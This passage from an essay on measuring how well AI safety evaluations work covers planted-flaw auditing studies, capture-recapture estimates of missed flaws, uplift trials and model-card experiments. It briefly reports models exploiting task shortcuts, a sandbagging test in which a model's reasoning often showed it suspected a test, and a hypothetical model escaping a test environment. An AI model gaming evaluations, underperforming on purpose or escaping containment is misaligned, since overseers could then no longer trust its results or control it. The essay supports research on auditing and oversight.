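The study also needs clean models, because a team that reports a flaw in every model will never miss one. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave the searching team pairs of nearly identical models and asked it to pick the one that had learned a hidden harmful behaviour. Guessing would be right half the time, so researchers should compare the team's score with 50% instead of zero. Giving the team single models, without saying how many are flawed, would be closer to real red-teaming and would also measure how often the team raises false alarms.

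The main obstacle is finding enough teams and flaws, because people who know a model's flaw can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by using an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

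With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. Access to summaries of earlier automated tests lowered it to 30.9%, partly because the agent followed leads from the summaries and explored less on its own. A developer should therefore test a whole team with its tools, since a tool that looks useful in isolation may not help the people or agents using it.

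The agent could make ten guesses in each run, and one correct guess counted as a success. These rates are therefore generous compared with a real investigation, where each wrong guess would take up the developer's time. But they provide a baseline for human teams. If an expensive red team finds no more planted flaws than a cheap agent does, the developer could use the agent and spend the money elsewhere.

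### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that emerges in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant the flaw by briefly training the model on a single topic, which can leave obvious traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such traces in 33 models and describes them as artificially strong compared with those from realistic training.

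In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to train the same harmless quirks into small models. One quirk was mentioning submarines whenever someone discussed the military. The researchers adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whichever method they used, but tools for inspecting the models' internal workings still found the quirks far more often with some methods than with others. The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the models' original training data, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise.

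Planting a flaw can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a realistic test model should reliably show the flaw, keep its general abilities and otherwise sound like the original. They had an AI agent audit 163 models with planted biases in medical reasoning. The agent found racial bias most easily, then gender bias, then age bias. Among models with racial bias, those that kept more of their medical competence revealed more of the bias, but among models with gender bias, those that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less. So no simple correction turns a detection rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws.

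Capability tests have a similar problem. Batalis (2026) points out in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that a model might spot errors that testers added to a laboratory protocol but be unable to help someone whose experiment has failed.

Developers could plant flaws by several methods and report the detection rate for each. They could also include natural flaws from their own discarded models, provided the team being tested hasn't heard of them. If planted flaws are usually easier to find than natural ones, a low detection rate is strong evidence that the team would miss natural flaws too, but a high rate is weaker evidence that it would find them.

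### Estimating what every team missed

Planted flaws can't show how many unknown flaws remain. To estimate that, a developer could give the same version of a model to two teams that don't communicate, then count how many of the same flaws both teams find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 are half of a total of 30. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. If only three flaws appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, of which the teams would have found 32.

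Estimates from such small numbers tend to be off, so researchers often use Chapman's version:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, and m is the number both found. The formula gives a total of about 30 in the first example and 83 in the second. Researchers have long used capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain after a software inspection, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026).

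The estimate assumes that the teams' findings are independent. Two teams that use the same published jailbreaks will find the same easy flaws and overlook the same hard ones. Their lists will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low.

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used several incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent had taken, and compared each estimate with the true number. In the main test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs, after Theodoro excluded another 23 for technical problems. In a simulation, Theodoro then made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that one of them couldn't record. The interval now contained the true number only 19% of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the estimate gave no sign of the problem.

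Developers can reduce this risk by choosing teams with different backgrounds and methods. They could also plant 20 flaws in the model and apply the formula to those alone. If the formula gives a total of 12, the estimate for the natural flaws is probably too low as well.

Judges must also decide when two reports describe the same flaw. If they count one flaw as two because the teams described it differently, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. The judges should agree on the rules before seeing the reports and should not know which team wrote each one.

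A related calculation uses reports from ordinary users to estimate the chance that the next report will describe a new defect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) divides the number of defects that only one person has reported by the total number of reports. If 1,000 reports include 20 such defects, the chance is about 2%. This could help a developer decide when to end the limited stage of a staged release, if the early users resemble later ones.

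This figure, which the paper calls an upper bound, is one only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the figure was at or above the true chance in only 53% of samples. The calculation also requires a count of how often people encounter each defect, so a list that records each defect once can't be used. Red-team reports can't replace user reports, because attackers deliberately look for defects.

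### Forecasts and repeated uplift trials

Testers could check whether a dangerous-capability evaluation predicts anything by registering a forecast before each release and having someone else score it afterwards. OpenAI has done this for everyday misbehaviour by replaying real conversations. For capabilities, testers could forecast, for example, that no outside group will get the model to finish a certain hacking exercise within six months for less than $10,000. Outside groups would then try. If they often succeeded, the evaluations would be underestimating what models can do.

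Evaluators should compare these forecasts with a simple forecast that nothing will change from the previous model. If a method beats the simple forecast 60% of the time, evaluators would need about 190 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 forecasts per release, this would take about ten releases, or more if one change in training affects several results at once. The main obstacle is that severe misuse is rare and often hidden, so most forecasts would have to concern milder events.

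Evaluators also need to set the scoring rules beforehand. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. When METR excluded successes that came from exploiting shortcuts, the estimate fell to about six hours. The lower figure is probably the better one, but an evaluator who can choose between the two after a release can make a poor forecast look good.

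Uplift trials would be more useful if researchers repeated them with each generation of models, keeping the tasks the same and recruiting new participants. One group would use the new model, another the previous model, and a third only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend scoring the model working alone, to find out whether people add anything to its answers.

The size of such a trial depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example. If 5% of people succeed without a model, detecting a fivefold improvement with 95% power takes about 77 people per group, almost exactly the size of Active Site's laboratory trial. Detecting a doubling takes about 715 per group. A fivefold threshold seems too lax, because a doubling could matter a lot if millions of people can use the model.

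Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift by dividing the success rate with the model by the rate without it. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio becomes infinite, and they would treat this as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial this can easily happen by chance. If ten people work without the model and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 60% chance that none of them succeeds, and a single success in the group with the model would then be enough to call for that scrutiny.

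Like METR, Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating uplift from benchmark scores for most new models and running human trials only as spot checks. But their review lists only nine public evaluations of uplift, which used different tasks and often didn't report how many people took part. That is too little data to work out which scores predict uplift. Repeated trials with the same tasks would provide the data needed.

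Participants can't carry out a real attack, so trials must use a safer task. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept such a task if uplift on it correlates at 0.25 or higher with uplift on the dangerous one. This is a low standard, because a correlation that weak explains only about 6% of the variation. Researchers also can't measure the correlation with a real attack, so they would have to show that uplift on one safe task predicts uplift on another and hope that the relationship extends to real attacks.

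### Model cards and the decisions people make with them

A trial of model cards could ask people who choose software at work to pick a model for a specific job. One model would have a serious limitation, such as poor accuracy in the language spoken by the people who would use it. Researchers would randomly assign participants to receive no card, a short card or a full system card. They would then measure whether participants chose the unsuitable model or deployed it without a necessary precaution.

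If half of the people without a card chose badly, detecting a fall to 40% with 80% power would take about 385 people in each of three groups, or 1,155 in total. Paying each person $50 would cost about $58,000, far less than Active Site's trial cost.

The main obstacle is that people in an experiment may read a model card much more carefully than they would at work. A platform such as Hugging Face could address this by randomly showing visitors different card formats and following up with those who deploy a model. Fewer people would probably respond than in an experiment, but the study would capture real deployment decisions.

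A second trial should test whether system cards help outside experts, because helping experts is the better justification for long cards. Researchers could plant weaknesses in the description of a safety test, such as a token budget that is too small, and randomly assign experts to cards with more or less detail. If experts with the longer card don't find more of these weaknesses, the extra detail may have little value for this purpose.

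### Early access by lottery

When a company has more eligible applicants for an early-access programme than it can admit at once, it could decide by lottery who gets access first. Half of the organisations would get the model immediately and the other half two or three months later. On average, the two groups should be alike in everything except access, unlike the American and Chinese firms that Mosk compared.

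The main outcome should be the number of serious flaws repaired, not the number found. Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June 2026. A trial of that size, with 75 organisations in each group, would have an 80% chance of detecting a 60% increase in repairs if the number of repairs typically varied by a factor of nearly three between otherwise similar organisations.

A drop in attacks would be much harder to detect. To show that early access halves the number of flaws attackers exploit, researchers would need to see about 50 exploited flaws in the group that waits. The 13 firms Mosk studied had about 6.5 exploited flaws a month in total, so a group half that size would take more than a year to reach 50. By then, other companies would probably have released comparable models.

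The two groups would also affect each other. If an organisation with early access fixes open-source code, everyone who uses that code benefits, including organisations still waiting for access. The trial would then underestimate the benefit to the public. Researchers could partly avoid this by putting organisations that share a lot of code in the same group.

### What medicine and aviation offer

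Kaur recalls that regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. Disasters such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, helped lead to the modern requirement that trials be adequately sized and have a plan registered in advance. AI developers could start registering their studies now, because they would only need to write down what they will test and which result would change their decision.

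Measuring the wrong outcome can make a harmful medical treatment look effective. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. The drugs suppressed them, but patients who took the drugs died at a higher rate than those given a placebo. Attack success rates and counts of blocked requests could mislead in the same way if they improve without any reduction in harm.

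The comparison breaks down in several ways:

- There are few developers. Dividing the twelve companies with safety frameworks into two groups would leave six in each, too few to learn much about rare harms.
- Models change quickly. A drug is the same molecule at the end of a trial, but a developer may have replaced its model by then.
- Attackers adapt. A filter that works during a trial may stop working once someone publishes a way around it. Bacteria also become resistant to drugs, but they don't read the trial report.
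- Catastrophes are rare. If safeguards halved a yearly risk of 1%, a decade would pass without a catastrophe about 95% of the time with them and 90% of the time without them.

Researchers can deal with the first two problems by randomising people or models instead of companies, and by testing methods that carry over from one model to the next. To account for attackers who adapt, they would have to repeat the test after a safeguard has been in use for several months. Catastrophes are harder to study because researchers must rely on milder outcomes and can't fully check whether these predict the severe ones.

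Aviation has made progress on rare disasters by studying near misses. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar system for AI could let company staff report that a model had escaped a test environment or that a filter had been off for a month, without first asking their employer's lawyers.

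Even in aviation, voluntary reports don't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. Aviation authorities can calculate rates from other data because they count flights and investigate crashes. Misuse of an AI model leaves no comparable physical evidence, and only the developer knows how many conversations took place.

### The ethics of leaving a safeguard out

Doctors generally consider it acceptable to assign patients to treatments at random only when there is real uncertainty about which is better, and those patients agree to take part. If a company switched off its biological-weapons filter for half of its users, the people at greatest risk would be strangers who hadn't agreed to the trial. A company shouldn't run that trial, however informative it would be.

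A company can make safer comparisons by having testers attack an unprotected copy of the model inside a secure laboratory, or by adding a new safeguard for a random half of users while everyone keeps the existing ones. The second design is easiest to justify when the new safeguard might also do harm, for example by blocking legitimate medical questions. It would measure the value of the new safeguard but not of the existing ones. An independent board should be able to stop the trial early, as such boards can in medicine.

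A lottery for early access is fair when the company can't serve everyone at once, but a company that could admit all applicants shouldn't delay some just to get a control group. Any lottery should also exempt organisations that are already under attack.

A frontier model trained to misbehave could do harm if someone stole it, so researchers who plant flaws should prefer mild ones and keep the copies secure. They also have to decide what to tell the red team, because people who know they are in a test may search harder than usual. A reasonable compromise is for the team to agree that some of its assignments over the next year will contain planted flaws, without knowing which.

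### Who would run the studies and what developers would share

No single organisation should control a planted-flaw study. The developer has to train the models because it has the weights, but an outside body should choose the flaws and keep the answers. A government institute could do this because it can already handle dangerous material. However, it shouldn't keep the answers for a study that tests its own red team. Vaccaro and colleagues also want government institutes to run a secure register where researchers could record plans for sensitive trials without publishing them.

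*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund studies of how well auditors perform, and publish the results. It also proposes a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises company auditors. Because developers profit from the models, they should probably pay most of the cost, but through a common fund, so that no company can choose who studies it or withdraw its money after a bad result. Independent funders may have to pay for the first studies, because a company gains little from showing that its own safety tests fail.

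Money would not be enough without data. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful cases and the exact number of trials. Researchers would need at least the following:

- exact counts of trials and failures, with the budget for each test and the reasons for excluding any runs
- copies of models from before and after the repairs that followed red-teaming
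- rates of misbehaviour and misuse after release, with the number of conversations searched
- dated records of who learned of each finding and what the company decided

OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning in evaluations since GPT-5. Apollo used this access to check whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when it appeared that high scores could block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of those runs its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test. Without the reasoning, the correct answers would have looked like stronger evidence against underperformance than they were.

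Customers' conversations are more sensitive, but researchers can study them without taking copies. They can send the company a program that counts a certain kind of misuse and receive only the totals, while an auditor inside the company checks that the company ran the program correctly. The totals would help attackers much less than the test questions would, so companies have less reason to keep them secret.
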